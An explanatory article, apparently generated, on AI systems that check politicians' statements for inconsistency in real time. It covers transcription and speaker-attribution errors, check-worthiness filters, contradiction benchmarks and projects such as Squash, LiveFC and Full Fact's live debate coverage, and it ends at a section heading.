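# AI systems that audit politicians' consistency in real time: risks and benefits

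## What a real-time consistency audit does

A consistency audit compares what a politician says now with their earlier statements, votes and promises, and with the factual record. Journalists have long done this by hand, a few claims at a time and mostly after the event. Software that combines speech recognition with large language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text) can now do much of this work during a debate or within a day of it. Here, "auditor" means the AI system that makes the comparison, and "operator" means the person, company, newsroom or state body that builds and configures it and publishes its output.

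The dispute over these tools is at least as much about who operates them as about the software. A voter who sees a real contradiction learns something, but the operator chose which politicians to monitor and which contradictions to show. That choice gives the operator agenda-setting power, which is influence over which people and issues the public thinks about, rather than what it concludes about them.

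### One sentence, four comparisons

Joan Pruitt, an invented state senator running for governor, says in a televised debate, "I have always opposed closing rural hospitals, and not one has closed since I took office."

An auditor can compare that sentence with an earlier statement, a vote, a promise or the facts. In 2023, Pruitt told a radio interviewer that the state ought to close some small hospitals. A year later, Pruitt voted for a budget that ended the subsidy for hospitals with fewer than 25 beds. A 2022 campaign leaflet included a pledge to keep every rural hospital open. The health department's register lists two closures since Pruitt took office.

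These comparisons require different material and different kinds of judgment. To check the vote, the auditor needs a roll-call record and a reading of the bill, since a senator may support a 900-page budget despite its clause on hospitals. To check the promise, the auditor has to compare a pledge with an outcome, because Pruitt's debate sentence agrees with the leaflet but the register conflicts with it. Only the comparison with the facts directly tests whether hospitals have closed.

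An inconsistency is a conflict between two statements, or between a statement and an act, whether or not either statement is false. If Pruitt has repeated "not one has closed" at every rally since the second closure, those statements are consistent with one another but all false. If she had instead changed her mind after reading figures on ambulance journeys, and had said in the debate only "I oppose closing rural hospitals", that would conflict with the radio interview, but neither statement would be false, because each reported what she thought at the time. But she said "always", which made her statement a claim about her own past, and the interview refutes that claim.

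The American fact-checking site PolitiFact built a rating around this distinction in 2008, the Flip-O-Meter, which it still uses. Reporters read a politician's statements and voting record, then award a No Flip, Half Flip or Full Flop. PolitiFact says the rating measures consistency without making a value judgment, and notes that voters often like politicians who compromise or adapt. In May 2026 Phil Berger, the Republican leader of the North Carolina Senate, dismissed a suspension of the state's gas tax as "a feel-good kind of thing". On October 7 he voted to suspend it. Berger said "sure" when asked whether his opinion had changed, and Specht (2026) rated the change a Full Flop the same day in *Did top NC Republican flip-flop on pausing state’s gas tax?*. Democrats attributed the change to the election 27 days away, but the rating does not assess Berger's reasons.

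### The working parts

An auditor of live speech has five parts, which run in order:

1. **Transcribe.** Speech recognition turns the audio into text, and a companion program works out who is speaking, so that an opponent's words do not end up on Pruitt's record.
2. **Pick claims.** A filter keeps the check-worthy claims, meaning statements that someone can check and that matter enough to be worth checking. "Good evening, Springfield" drops out.
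3. **Retrieve the record.** A search collects the old interviews, votes, pledges and official data that bear on each claim.
4. **Judge.** A model compares the claim with what the search found and assigns a verdict, the label that the auditor publishes: supported, disputed, inconsistent or unverifiable, for instance.
5. **Display.** The verdict appears on a screen, preferably with its evidence.

An error in one part carries over to the parts after it. If the transcript drops the word "not", every later part may correctly process a sentence that nobody said. If each of the first four parts were right nine times in ten, and their errors were independent, all four would be right for only about 66 claims in 100 (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

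Human fact-checkers work in a somewhat different order. *How does Automated Fact Checking work?* (2021), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes them choosing a claim, looking for an existing check, researching the story and writing it up. They may ask the speaker for an explanation during the research and for a correction afterwards. An auditor that publishes within seconds has no time to do either. In Berger's case, asking him directly settled the matter.

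"Real time" can mean anything from seconds to about a day. *LiveFC* (V and Setty, 2024) describes a system that checks live audio within seconds. Chatbots are about as fast, but someone has to ask them. Human fact-checkers have worked live too. According to Duke Magazine, the Duke University app FactStream sent fact checks from three newsrooms to phones as the president spoke. The Flip-O-Meter checked Berger in a day. *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) tests a system on claims less than 24 hours old, which it says must be decided within hours. The paper adds that evidence on such claims is thin and still changing. This is mostly a problem when checking claims against the facts. Pruitt's interview, vote and leaflet existed long before the debate, so an auditor with a good archive could have had them ready.

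### How to measure accuracy

Suppose that Pruitt's debate contains 20 real inconsistencies. The auditor raises 25 flags, of which 15 are right.

- **Precision** is the share of the flags that are right: 15/25, or 0.60.
- **Recall** is the share of the real cases that the system flags: 15/20, or 0.75.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 0.67.

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two, so an operator can't earn a good score by flagging everything. If the debate ran to 400 sentences and the auditor flagged them all, recall would be perfect, precision would be 0.05 and F1 about 0.10. Where there are several possible verdicts, macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for each, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. But a single F1 score doesn't show how many errors are wrong flags and how many are missed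 cases. The ten wrong flags in the example harm the politicians they accuse, while the five missed cases leave voters uninformed, and an operator may care more about one than the other.

In practice, the "20 real inconsistencies" come from people who read the transcript and label it. Inter-annotator agreement is the extent to which people who label the same items independently give the same labels. Suppose two people label the same 100 pairs of statements, each marks 20 pairs as inconsistent, and their labels match on 90 pairs. If they had each placed their 20 marks at random, their labels would still match on 68 pairs on average (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68). A statistic called kappa corrects for this chance agreement. Here it is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

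In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) had two people sort 100 replies from Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, by whether the reply called a post true, false or mixed, or declined to rule. The two agreed on 84 percent of replies, with a kappa of 0.76. When both chose true or false, they agreed 99 percent of the time; nearly all the disagreements were over what counted as mixed. They only had to identify a verdict Grok had already given. Deciding whether a politician has contradicted herself is presumably harder, and an audit's accuracy score can't be more reliable than the labels used to calculate it.

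### From Truth Teller to chatbots

The first prominent attempt to automate the work came from the Washington Post in January 2013. Its national political editor, Steven Ginsberg, had watched Michele Bachmann speak to a few dozen people in an Iowa parking lot in 2011 and noticed that nobody there seemed to realize many of her claims were untrue. With a $50,000 grant from the Knight Foundation (Poynter, 2013), the paper built a prototype called Truth Teller in three months.

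In *Debuting Truth Teller from the Washington Post*, Haik, who ran digital news at the Post, described software that transcribed a video and then looked for passages that resembled entries in a database of facts and earlier fact checks. It measured resemblance partly by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into another. This measure handles misspellings well but can miss differences in meaning, since "I will not raise taxes" and "I will now raise taxes" are one character apart. Haik planned to make the software handle paraphrase and negation later. One demonstration video linked an existing fact check to House Speaker John Boehner's false claim that higher taxes on the wealthiest would destroy 700,000 jobs. Raeburn, in *The Truth Teller*, wondered whether the software could ever return "I don't know" when the truth was unclear. The Post tried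 it out in Virginia's 2013 race for governor. A few months later, Poynter (2014) found it "well into beta", and the phone app that Haik wanted for the 2016 election had not yet been released.

Duke University's Squash got closer to the goal. PolitiFact's founder, Bill Adair, ran the project and gives an unusually frank account of it in *The lessons of Squash, our groundbreaking automated fact-checking platform* (2021). Squash sent audio to Google's transcription service, used a filter called ClaimBuster to pick out the factual claims, and searched a database of published fact checks for a match. A summary of the match appeared on screen seconds after the politician had spoken.

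Adair got chills when the system worked, but it often failed. It transcribed a remark about a storm that had swept through Iowa as "armpit sweat". It matched a sentence of Donald Trump's about men on the moon with a fact check about road permits because both contained the word "years". The team had to build a tool that let a human editor reject bad matches. The display also caused problems, though Adair had expected it to be the easy part. Each summary stayed on screen for 15 seconds so that people could read it, but by then the candidates might have made two more claims, and viewers had to guess whose statement was "False".

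Adair's greatest frustration, though, was how rarely Squash found a match. It found only two in more than an hour of one news conference by President Biden. Too few fact checks had been published, and the team estimated that it needed dozens on a single candidate before the system became useful, which ruled out state and local politics. Adair ended the project after four years, with the tool not quite ready for general use. The supply of fact checks has not recovered since, and Duke Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (2026) counts about 4 percent fewer fact-checking projects than a year earlier.

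The lack of a stored match matters less than it did, because newer systems do their own research. Arya and colleagues built one that combines a language model with web search and needs no stored match. Caulfield (2026), in *Manual fact-checking is over*, left an AI agent to check 82 photos from X overnight and had the results by morning. Some relied on old debunkings, but many were new work that Caulfield considered beyond almost any human checker. Full Fact's 2021 judgment that fully automated verification was a very long way from useful has quickly become outdated.

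Voters have also begun to run small audits of their own. *Voters are increasingly using AI chatbots to fact-check and compare candidates* (Javaid, 2026) reports that before the 2026 midterms, some voters asked chatbots to research their ballots and help them decide. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) cites a survey in which two in five Americans had used AI to look up election information. It also describes a test of more than 3,000 voter guides from six popular chatbots, in which ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that did not exist. Such an error is a reason for caution about trusting these tools to retrieve a voting record.

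A chatbot waits for a question, so the voter picks the claim. An auditor that runs unprompted leaves that choice to its operator.

### Forethought's reliability tracking

*Design Sketches*, published by the research organization Forethought in December 2025, has one of the more explicit plans for a standing auditor. It proposes "reliability tracking", a browser widget that rates public figures on their past statements. The system would first compile a database of what a person has said in public, then sample individual claims, date them, and sort them by kind. A language model would score factual claims on whether they agree with primary sources, predictions on whether they came true, and promises on whether the speaker kept them in reasonable time. The system would then combine the scores into a separate rating for each kind of claim, which readers could open to inspect the method.

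Scoring factual accuracy and promise-keeping separately is useful because Pruitt might quote statistics accurately but break most of her promises, and a single score would make her look average at both.

Forethought offers best guesses about how to handle difficult cases. The system would score a vague claim by averaging over its plausible meanings, weighted by their likelihood. If "I stood up for rural hospitals" has a 70 percent chance of meaning something true and a 30 percent chance of meaning something false, it scores 0.7, though someone or something has to set those weights. On contested subjects, users could name the sources they trust, so two voters would presumably see different ratings for the same politician. The system would also track who makes interesting claims and who deletes old ones, to discourage people from saying only dull things or deleting claims that now look bad.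 Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost between cents and hundreds of dollars. It is more concerned about trust and lawsuits, and recommends an open method to address both.

None of the three scores compares one statement with another, or a statement with a vote, so Berger's change of mind on the gas tax would not lower any of them. A consistency audit would have to add those comparisons and a way to show a reversal without implying that the politician lied.

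People outside newsrooms can also build the tools for a consistency audit. *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) relays a report that a staffer for Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, built a program that scanned 114,647 posts, mostly by House lawmakers and journalists. It logged which Democrats had defended Jeffries against racist attacks and drafted one-liners for him to use on Republicans. Jeffries' office said that he did not know about the program and never used its material. The program did not audit consistency, but a party that can collect and sort its opponents' posts already has much of what an audit requires.

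Voters may judge a politician better if they can see the politician's record while he or she is speaking, and politicians who expect this may mislead them less. But whoever runs the auditor could decide whose contradictions the public sees.

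## How claims are picked out of live speech

To produce a list of claims with the speakers' names, an AI auditor must transcribe the audio, split the text into sentences, pick out the claims, and rewrite each one so that it makes sense alone. An error at any step can attribute a readable sentence to the wrong politician, and readers could not tell from the sentence alone.

### From sound to words

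Researchers measure transcription accuracy by word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, drops or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. *When Misinformation Speaks and Converses* (Chun, Zhang and Lee, 2026) cites a rate of about 2.5 percent for OpenAI's speech recognizer Whisper on audiobook readings, and about 18 percent for a 2020 podcast collection that predates Whisper. Part of that gap reflects the older software, but debates are probably still harder to transcribe than audiobooks because the speakers interrupt each other.

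The average also doesn't show which words were wrong. A missing "um" does no harm, but suppose Joan Pruitt, the invented senator, says that a hospital lost fifteen nurses and the transcript has "fifty". The auditor looks up the staffing figures, finds fifteen, and marks her claim as disputed even though she gave the right number. Chun and colleagues report that the recognizer's confidence scores are an unreliable guide to where the errors are, so they are little help here.

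### Who is speaking

Splitting a recording by speaker is called diarization. Its error rate is the share of speech time that the software misses, falsely detects or assigns to the wrong person. For *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), research assistants corrected the software's speaker labels for seven city meetings. The error rate was 7.6 percent overall but 17 to 22 percent in Brockton, where the recordings were noisier and people talked over one another. The true figures are probably a little higher, since the assistants started from the software's draft. Even with that shared starting point, their labels differed from one another's by about 15 percent.

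Confusing two speakers is a worse error for an auditor than missing speech, because it attributes a statement to someone who didn't make it, while missed speech only leaves a claim unchecked. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026) separates these errors for eight commercial and open systems on clean recordings of meetings. Total error ranged from 18 to 44 percent. Most of it was missed speech, and some of that came from the way certain systems report pauses. Confusion between speakers accounted for 4 to 12 percent.

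Live diarization is harder because the software must label speakers before it has the whole recording. *Slots Are Not Speakers* (2026) tested a live system on court hearings with up to 23 speakers. The system found four speakers in every hearing, and its error rate was 51.9 percent. Adding a step that linked each stretch of speech to a lasting identity cut that rate to 24.9 percent. When words placed under the wrong name were counted as errors, the word error rate fell even more, from 82.7 to 24.4 percent.

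Identifying the speaker should be much easier in a debate between two people with separate microphones than in a courtroom, though it may not be in a committee hearing. In a consistency audit, a misattributed statement also stays in the speaker's record after the broadcast. If the system attributes "we should close them all" to Pruitt when her opponent said it, it will compare what she says next year with a sentence she never spoke.

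### Making sentences stand alone

Politicians mostly say "he", "they" and "that bill" instead of using names. *FactFinders at CheckThat! 2024* (Li, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2024) found that only 12.2 percent of some 22,500 sentences from political transcripts named a person. Searching for "He voted against it twice" is useless, so newer systems use a language model to replace pronouns and words like "yesterday" with what they refer to. The software also has to recognize different names for the same person. Full Fact's *How AI helps us detect 100,000 potential claims a day* (2021) describes the work of linking "Johnson", "the PM" and "BoJo".

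The rewrite can go wrong in several ways. If Pruitt says "He closed two of them" about the governor, just after the moderator has mentioned her running mate, the model may attribute the closures to the running mate. If she says "Oh sure, I want every hospital shut", the transcript loses her sarcastic tone, and her words read as a confession. And if the moderator asks "Did you vote to end the subsidy?" and she answers "Yes, twice", neither sentence contains the whole claim, so a filter that reads one sentence at a time will probably drop her answer.

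Software judges claims slightly better when it has more context. Chun and colleagues report a test on 1,000 two-person dialogues in which software judged whether claims were true. Its F1 was 0.68 when it saw the preceding 15 seconds and 0.71 when it saw the whole dialogue. A live auditor can use only what people have already said.

An operator who prints even a correct rewrite in quotation marks misquotes the politician. Chun and colleagues suggest attaching a three-to-ten-second clip with the speaker's name, which would let listeners catch most of the errors described so far.

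### What counts as worth checking

The auditor now has a long list of sentences and has to choose among them. The best-known attempt to teach software this choice is ClaimBuster, the filter that Duke's Squash used. Arslan, Hassan and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims*, describe the data behind it: 23,533 sentences that candidates spoke in American presidential debates from 1960 to 2016. Paid coders, mostly students, gave each sentence one of three labels:

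- **Non-factual**, such as "I think the Head Start program is a great program."
- **Factual but unimportant**, such as "I was Governor of Georgia for four years."
- **Check-worthy**, such as "When they tried to reduce taxes, he voted against that 127 times."

About 66 percent of the sentences were labeled non-factual, 10 percent factual but unimportant, and 24 percent check-worthy. A factual sentence counts as check-worthy if the general public would want to know whether it is true, which a coder can only guess. The team relied on the 101 coders, out of 405, who agreed most with three experts. When these coders disagreed with the experts, they most often marked an unimportant fact as check-worthy. They could skip sentences they were unsure of, and at least one of them skipped about a fifth of the sentences.

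Professional fact-checkers also disagree about which claims to check. For *A Context-Aware Approach for Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates*, Gencheva, Koychev and colleagues (2019) collected the sentences that nine news and fact-checking outlets had picked from the same four debates in 2016. Out of 5,415 sentences, at least one outlet picked 880. Of those, 492 were picked by just one outlet each, and only one sentence was picked by all nine. NPR made 371 annotations and the Washington Post 95, so some of the disagreement is about how much to check. Gencheva and colleagues also attribute it to each outlet following its own editorial line.

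Written criteria reduce disagreement about which claims are worth checking but do not eliminate it. Hyben, Kula and colleagues (2026), in *MultiCW*, count a claim as check-worthy if it matters for public policy or welfare, if people dispute it, if it could change opinions or behavior, or if it comes from an influential source. Whether a claim is disputed or could change opinions depends on the audience and the timing, and a governor's remark meets the influential-source criterion more easily than a challenger's. When three experts labeled claims simply as check-worthy or not for *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026), a study of hate speech, their agreement was 0.57 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa.

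Whether a sentence can be checked at all is a more objective question. In *ContextClaim*, Li, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2026) report an F1 of about 0.90 for identifying such sentences in political speeches and debates. But 64 percent of the sentences in their test set counted as checkable, which is far too many for a newsroom to check or a television screen to show, so somebody still has to decide which ones matter. Fact-checkers do not check a random sample of what people say in public, as *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) points out. A count of one party's false claims therefore partly reflects what the checkers chose to look at.

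These filters have another defect when used for consistency audits. ClaimBuster's coders labeled "I'm simply not going to do that" as non-factual because it is a promise, and they labeled opinions the same way. Those labels make sense for fact-checking, but an auditor needs promises and opinions to catch broken promises and changed positions. A filter trained on ClaimBuster's labels would tend to discard such sentences before any comparison took place, probably including "I oppose closing rural hospitals."

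### Scores from ClaimBuster to 2026

After ClaimBuster, much of the work moved to CheckThat!, a yearly competition in which teams run their software on the same data. The *Overview of the CLEF-2018 CheckThat! Lab* (2018) describes the first edition, which used professional fact-checkers' selections as the standard, whereas ClaimBuster's standard came from its own coders. The winning methods followed wider trends in the field. Li and colleagues list support vector machines and simple neural networks in 2018, networks that read a sentence word by word in 2019, and the language model RoBERTa in 2020.

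Li and colleagues won the English contest in 2024 against 25 other teams, with an F1 of 0.802 on the check-worthy class. They took Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and trained it further (fine-tuned it) on the competition's labeled sentences. Scores were lower in other languages. *IAI Group at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) reports that the winning score in Arabic was 0.569. When Li and colleagues ran their model five times on the same sentences, it gave the same answer every time for about 94 percent of them. For the rest, whether a claim went forward depended on the run.

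Detecting check-worthy claims is still an unsolved problem, but it is not one of the three tasks in the 2026 CheckThat! competition. Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026) say in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* that experts have repeatedly stressed its importance. In *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection*, Amatya, V and Setty (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 a list of criteria and six examples. On sentences from the 2016 presidential debates, the models reached F1 scores of 0.69 and 0.63 respectively on the check-worthy class. On English data from CheckThat! 2024, they reached 0.73 and 0.76.

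The much weaker Llama 2 had averaged 0.92 on what appears to be the same CheckThat! set. It had been trained on 22,499 examples of what these labelers considered worth checking, while the newer models had been given six. Its average dropped to 0.82 on the competition's final test set, so some of what it had learned was specific to one collection. Hyben and colleagues found the same pattern across 16 languages, where smaller fine-tuned models beat 15 larger ones given only instructions.

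A correction that Amatya and colleagues propose points the same way. For each new sentence, the software finds the most similar sentences that people have already labeled. It works out how far the model's scores for those were too high or too low on average, and shifts the new score by that amount:

corrected score = model's score + average of (human label − model's score) over the similar sentences

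Giving Claude Opus 4.6 ten similar labeled sentences as examples raised its score on the 2016 debates from 0.63 to about 0.72. The gain came from the labelers' preferences reflected in those examples, since the model itself had not changed. More capable models have come out since, but better reasoning probably helps less here than knowing what a given newsroom cares about. An operator could use the same method to make the filter follow the operator's own preferences, good or bad.

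Some of the errors that remained after the correction are debatable. A small model, Gemma 3 4B, flagged "I was in the Senate before I became secretary of state", which is factual and easy to check, so the flag counts as an error only because the coders had called the sentence unimportant. The model also still missed "I have no loans from Russia", which the coders had called check-worthy. That error would have let a politically important denial go unexamined.

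### LiveFC and the Biden–Trump debate

LiveFC, from 2024, combines all these steps and also gives verdicts. Whisper transcribes the stream. Every half second, a second program analyzes the latest five seconds of audio and matches the voices to those detected earlier. A small language model, Mistral-7b, rewrites the sentences, and a fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa model picks out the check-worthy ones. Mistral-7b then breaks each claim into questions, and the system searches the web, scholarly articles and a store of 280,000 fact checks for answers. Another fine-tuned model compares the claim with each piece of evidence, and the majority result determines whether the claim is labeled "supported" or "disputed", with no label for claims on which the evidence is inconclusive.

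V and Setty tested the tool's components on data from Factiverse, the Norwegian company behind it. Claim detection reached a macro-F1 of 0.90, compared with 0.70 for GPT-4, and verdicts reached 0.71, compared with GPT-4's 0.63. Of the 100 sentences in the test set, 38 were check-worthy and 12 of those were false, so a few different answers would noticeably change the verdict score.

The detection score also seems to depend a good deal on testing with the developer's own data. Amatya and colleagues, two of whom work at Factiverse, tested a startup's production version of XLM-RoBERTa on the 2016 debates and on CheckThat! 2024. Averaging its F1 scores for the two classes gives a macro-F1 of about 0.70 on each dataset. This may not be the same model, but an operator should expect a score closer to 0.70 than 0.90 on unfamiliar material.

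The larger trial was the debate between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in June 2024:

| Speaker | Claims listed | Supported | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 352 | 147 | 205 |
| Biden | 339 | 169 | 170 |
| Total | 691 | 316 | 375 |

V and Setty compared this output with PolitiFact's. LiveFC found all 30 claims that PolitiFact checked, and it agreed with PolitiFact's verdicts at a weighted F1 of 0.87, which averages the classes in proportion to their size, and a macro-F1 of 0.84. That is a strong result for software that works within seconds, on the claims that professionals thought most worth their time.

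But the comparison covers only those 30 claims, about 4 percent of the list. Nobody compared the other 661 verdicts, which include most of the 375 "disputed" labels, with a professional's. Finding all 30 is also less impressive for a system that lists nearly everything. V and Setty acknowledge that some of the claims were false positives or too minor to matter. They say they removed these afterwards, but a live audience would have seen them.

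The debate lasted about 90 minutes, so LiveFC listed more than seven claims a minute, or about two in the 15 seconds that Squash gave viewers to read one summary. Journalists can use such a list as a set of leads, and the best practical evidence for the tool comes from this use. Danish fact-checkers tried it during the European Parliament election of June 2024, and it caught important claims that they would otherwise have missed. For television, a person or software would have to cut the list to a few dozen claims, and that selection would determine most of what the public sees.

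### How Full Fact checks a debate live

Full Fact relies on people to pick out claims. Its *Multitasking, AI tools and 22,785 words of preparation* (2025) describes how it covered the first televised debate of Britain's 2024 general election, between Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer. Between four and ten fact-checkers normally work on such an event in one shared document. One of them writes down each claim that might be checkable, with help from an automatic transcript. Others look into the claims and add notes or verdicts. At least two editors decide what to publish and review the wording before it goes out.

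Most of the speed comes from work done beforehand. Politicians repeat themselves, so the team keeps a file of claims it has already checked, with verdicts and sources. By polling day in 2024, the file was 22,785 words long. During a debate, software compares the transcript with earlier checks and alerts the staff to repeats, which they look at first. The staff have to improvise when a claim is new. When Liz Truss told her party's conference in 2022 that she was the first prime minister to have attended a comprehensive school, a fact-checker started contacting former prime ministers' schools and found that Theresa May had attended one too.

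According to Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025), the first version of the matching software compared sentences by meaning and often confused different people or places. The developers added a component that recognizes names and trained another model to predict real matches. In a consistency audit, the same confusion could lead the system to attribute one politician's old claim to another.

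Full Fact also uses software to score claims for check-worthiness, but as of February 2025 it never used a model to judge whether a claim was true, because it considered the answers unreliable. LiveFC uses a model to judge every claim it lists. Full Fact published just over 20 posts during the hour-long Sunak–Starmer debate, so LiveFC's rate of output was more than 20 times as high.

Full Fact's method has drawbacks too. It takes up to ten skilled people, and Full Fact admits that it can't always staff live events as it would like. It also favors familiar claims, since those are the ones in the file. But a named editor approves each post, so a misquoted politician has someone to call, and a colleague can ask a politician's staff for a correction while the debate is still in the news. An operator could keep many of these advantages and still gain from automation by having software build the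 long list and the archive while editors choose from them.

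## How a system decides that two statements conflict

Once an auditing system has attributed a claim to the right speaker, it needs older statements to compare it with and a way to decide whether two statements conflict. Some pairs are easy to judge, like Joan Pruitt's debate claim and her earlier radio interview, and software judges these about as well as people do. Both do worse when the conflict depends on background knowledge or political values. The main published test doesn't cover whether the politician had a good reason to change position, which may be the hardest question.

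### Entailment, contradiction and neither

Researchers usually start from a task called natural language inference, or NLI. The system receives two texts and picks one of three labels. The first text entails the second if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. The two contradict each other if they can't both be true. Otherwise the pair is neutral. "The state closed two hospitals in 2021" entails "The state closed a hospital in 2021" and contradicts "No hospital closed in 2021". Its pairing with "School meals should be free" is neutral.

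The correct labels come from people, who disagree more than one might expect. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a case in which 100 people compared "Technological advances generally come in waves that crest and eventually subside" with "Advances in electronics come in waves". Eighty-two chose entailment, 17 neutral and one contradiction, depending on how they thought electronics related to technology in general.

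NLI also misses much of what people mean by political inconsistency. In *Misleading through Inconsistency*, Sagimbayeva, Bahçeci and Weber (2025) imagine a politician who says that the family deserves special protection and also that parents should pay for daycare themselves. Both statements could be true, so they don't contradict each other, but many voters would find them inconsistent.

A system can also flag a conflict where none exists. A university may have one leave policy for faculty and a stricter one for temporary staff, and the two look contradictory even though no employee is subject to both. *CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) searches for contradictions in organizations' rulebooks and counts a pair only if some situation falls under both rules and no single course of action would satisfy both. This test carries over to politics fairly well. Pruitt can consistently oppose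 closing the only hospital in a county and support closing one of five in the state capital.

### Three types of inconsistency

Sagimbayeva and colleagues replace the single label "contradiction" with three types of inconsistency.

A surface contradiction is visible from the wording alone. For example, a reader who knows nothing about the yellow party can tell that "We support the yellow party" conflicts with "We never want to collaborate with the yellow party".

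Readers need some knowledge of the world to spot a factual inconsistency. One example is a party that promises both extensive social benefits and lower taxes for everyone. Taxes usually fund benefits, so each promise makes the other less believable, though a government could keep both by borrowing. Despite the name, a factual inconsistency doesn't require either statement to be false. Checking a statement against outside data is a separate task with its own error rates.

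Two statements have a value inconsistency, also called an indirect inconsistency, when they serve opposite values without challenging each other's truth. One example is a politician who votes for stricter data privacy rules while working on very precise targeted advertising, which usually depends on collecting a lot of personal data.

They also give a real case from Germany, where the far-right AfD called in its manifesto for fewer farm subsidies, then sided with protesting farmers and demanded that their diesel tax refund be doubled. This counts as a factual inconsistency because a reader has to know that the refund is a kind of subsidy to see the conflict.

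The auditor's own politics can most easily affect the result when judging value inconsistencies. In the daycare example, someone who thinks that protecting families means paying for childcare will see a conflict, while a conservative who thinks it means helping a parent stay at home may see none. To flag the pair, the system has to adopt one view of what the value requires.

### How people and models score

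Sagimbayeva and colleagues built a benchmark of 698 pairs of short statements in English. Most of the material comes from Wahl-O-Mat and Smartvote, German and Swiss websites that match voters with parties or candidates by their answers to policy questions. The team made surface contradictions by pairing a policy statement with a comment from a party that opposed it, and consistent pairs by using a comment from a party that agreed. They drew unrelated pairs at random. For factual and value inconsistencies, they had language models find or write many of the pairs, then edited the results by hand. They also searched the news for parties that had contradicted themselves, but these cases were fairly rare and slow to collect. Only about 20 of the examples they gathered by hand ended up in the benchmark.

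At least five people labeled each pair, and the majority decided the label. About 16 percent of pairs ended in a tie, which the team broke at random. The final count was 183 surface contradictions, 122 factual inconsistencies, 179 value inconsistencies, 96 consistent pairs and 118 unrelated ones.

The team measured agreement among the labelers with Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of people:

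alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

As with kappa, an alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The labelers scored 0.507 when they only had to separate inconsistent, consistent and unrelated pairs, and 0.528 with all five labels, on a version of alpha that penalizes near misses less. Both scores mean that they disagreed about half as often as chance would predict. If individual labels were distributed like the final ones, two people choosing at random would disagree on about 47 percent of pairs, and these labelers disagreed on about 23 percent.

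An error caused some participants to see the same pairs more than once, 190 pairs in all. They sometimes changed their answers, most often from factual to value inconsistency.

The team used the Matthews correlation coefficient to score how well models and individual people predicted the majority label. A score of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means chance. To estimate the highest realistic score, they resampled the existing labels to imitate a new panel of annotators.

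| Label | One person | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3.3 70B | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent, any type | 0.617 | 0.619 | 0.633 | 0.786 |
| Surface contradiction | 0.418 | 0.328 | 0.388 | 0.675 |
| Factual inconsistency | 0.256 | 0.183 | 0.215 | 0.573 |
| Value inconsistency | 0.248 | 0.174 | 0.278 | 0.591 |

The two models judge whether a pair of statements is inconsistent about as well as one person does. Both people and models fall far below the upper bound on performance when identifying the type of inconsistency. Llama 3.3 70B overused the label "value inconsistency", and the older GPT-3.5 overused "factual inconsistency". Two auditing systems running on different models could therefore describe the same politician's record quite differently. An operator would be wise to publish the label "inconsistent" without the type.

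Disagreement among human labelers limits the score any model can reach. Suppose 60 percent of labelers would call a pair of statements inconsistent and 40 percent would not. A random panel of five would have a majority for "inconsistent" only about 68 percent of the time. Even a model that knew the exact split and always gave the more popular answer would be marked wrong on about a third of such pairs.

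More careful labeling would only partly reduce these disagreements. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) reports that people who label natural language inference (NLI) pairs are generally confident even where they disagree, which suggests that they often interpret the pairs differently rather than guess. An auditor's verdict that "four of five reviewers saw a conflict" would therefore be more honest than "inconsistent".

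### What newer models can do

GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 both date from 2024. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on classification tasks from 14 political science studies. The three researchers, all PhD students, labeled the same texts from the same written instructions. Apart from one older and weaker model, the models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another, and the texts that divided the students tended to divide the models too. Clearer instructions raised agreement among people and between people and models.

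These tasks involved labeling single texts, so they don't directly test whether a system can detect contradictions. But the results suggest that defining inconsistency precisely may improve a system's verdicts more than using a stronger model would.

Sami and colleagues inserted 100 contradictions into a local government's personnel policies and 50 into a university's regulations, then had GPT-5.1 judge pairs of clauses that an earlier search had picked out. When the model saw only the two clauses, it found 81 of the government contradictions and wrongly flagged 29 pairs. When it also saw the five clauses on either side of each, it found 76 and wrongly flagged only 5, which raised F1 from 0.77 to 0.84. On the university's regulations, the added context cut wrong flags from 29 to 6 and raised F1 from 0.71 to 0.87. An older model trained specifically for natural language inference (NLI) scored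 an F1 of 0.61 on the government policies and 0.47 on the university regulations.

Context helped because rulebooks often state a general rule in one clause and the exception in the next. Politicians talk the same way. If Pruitt said "I'd close it" and then "but only if we can't find a doctor", an archive that stored the two sentences separately would make her appear to contradict herself when she hadn't.

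Scores on politicians would probably be lower, partly because campaign speeches, unlike rulebooks, are often not meant to be precise. The language models in the test also found 82 to 94 percent of the contradictions within single government documents, but only 55 to 59 percent of those between two documents. Most conflicts in a politician's record would be between two sources, such as an interview and a debate.

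### When there was a reason to change

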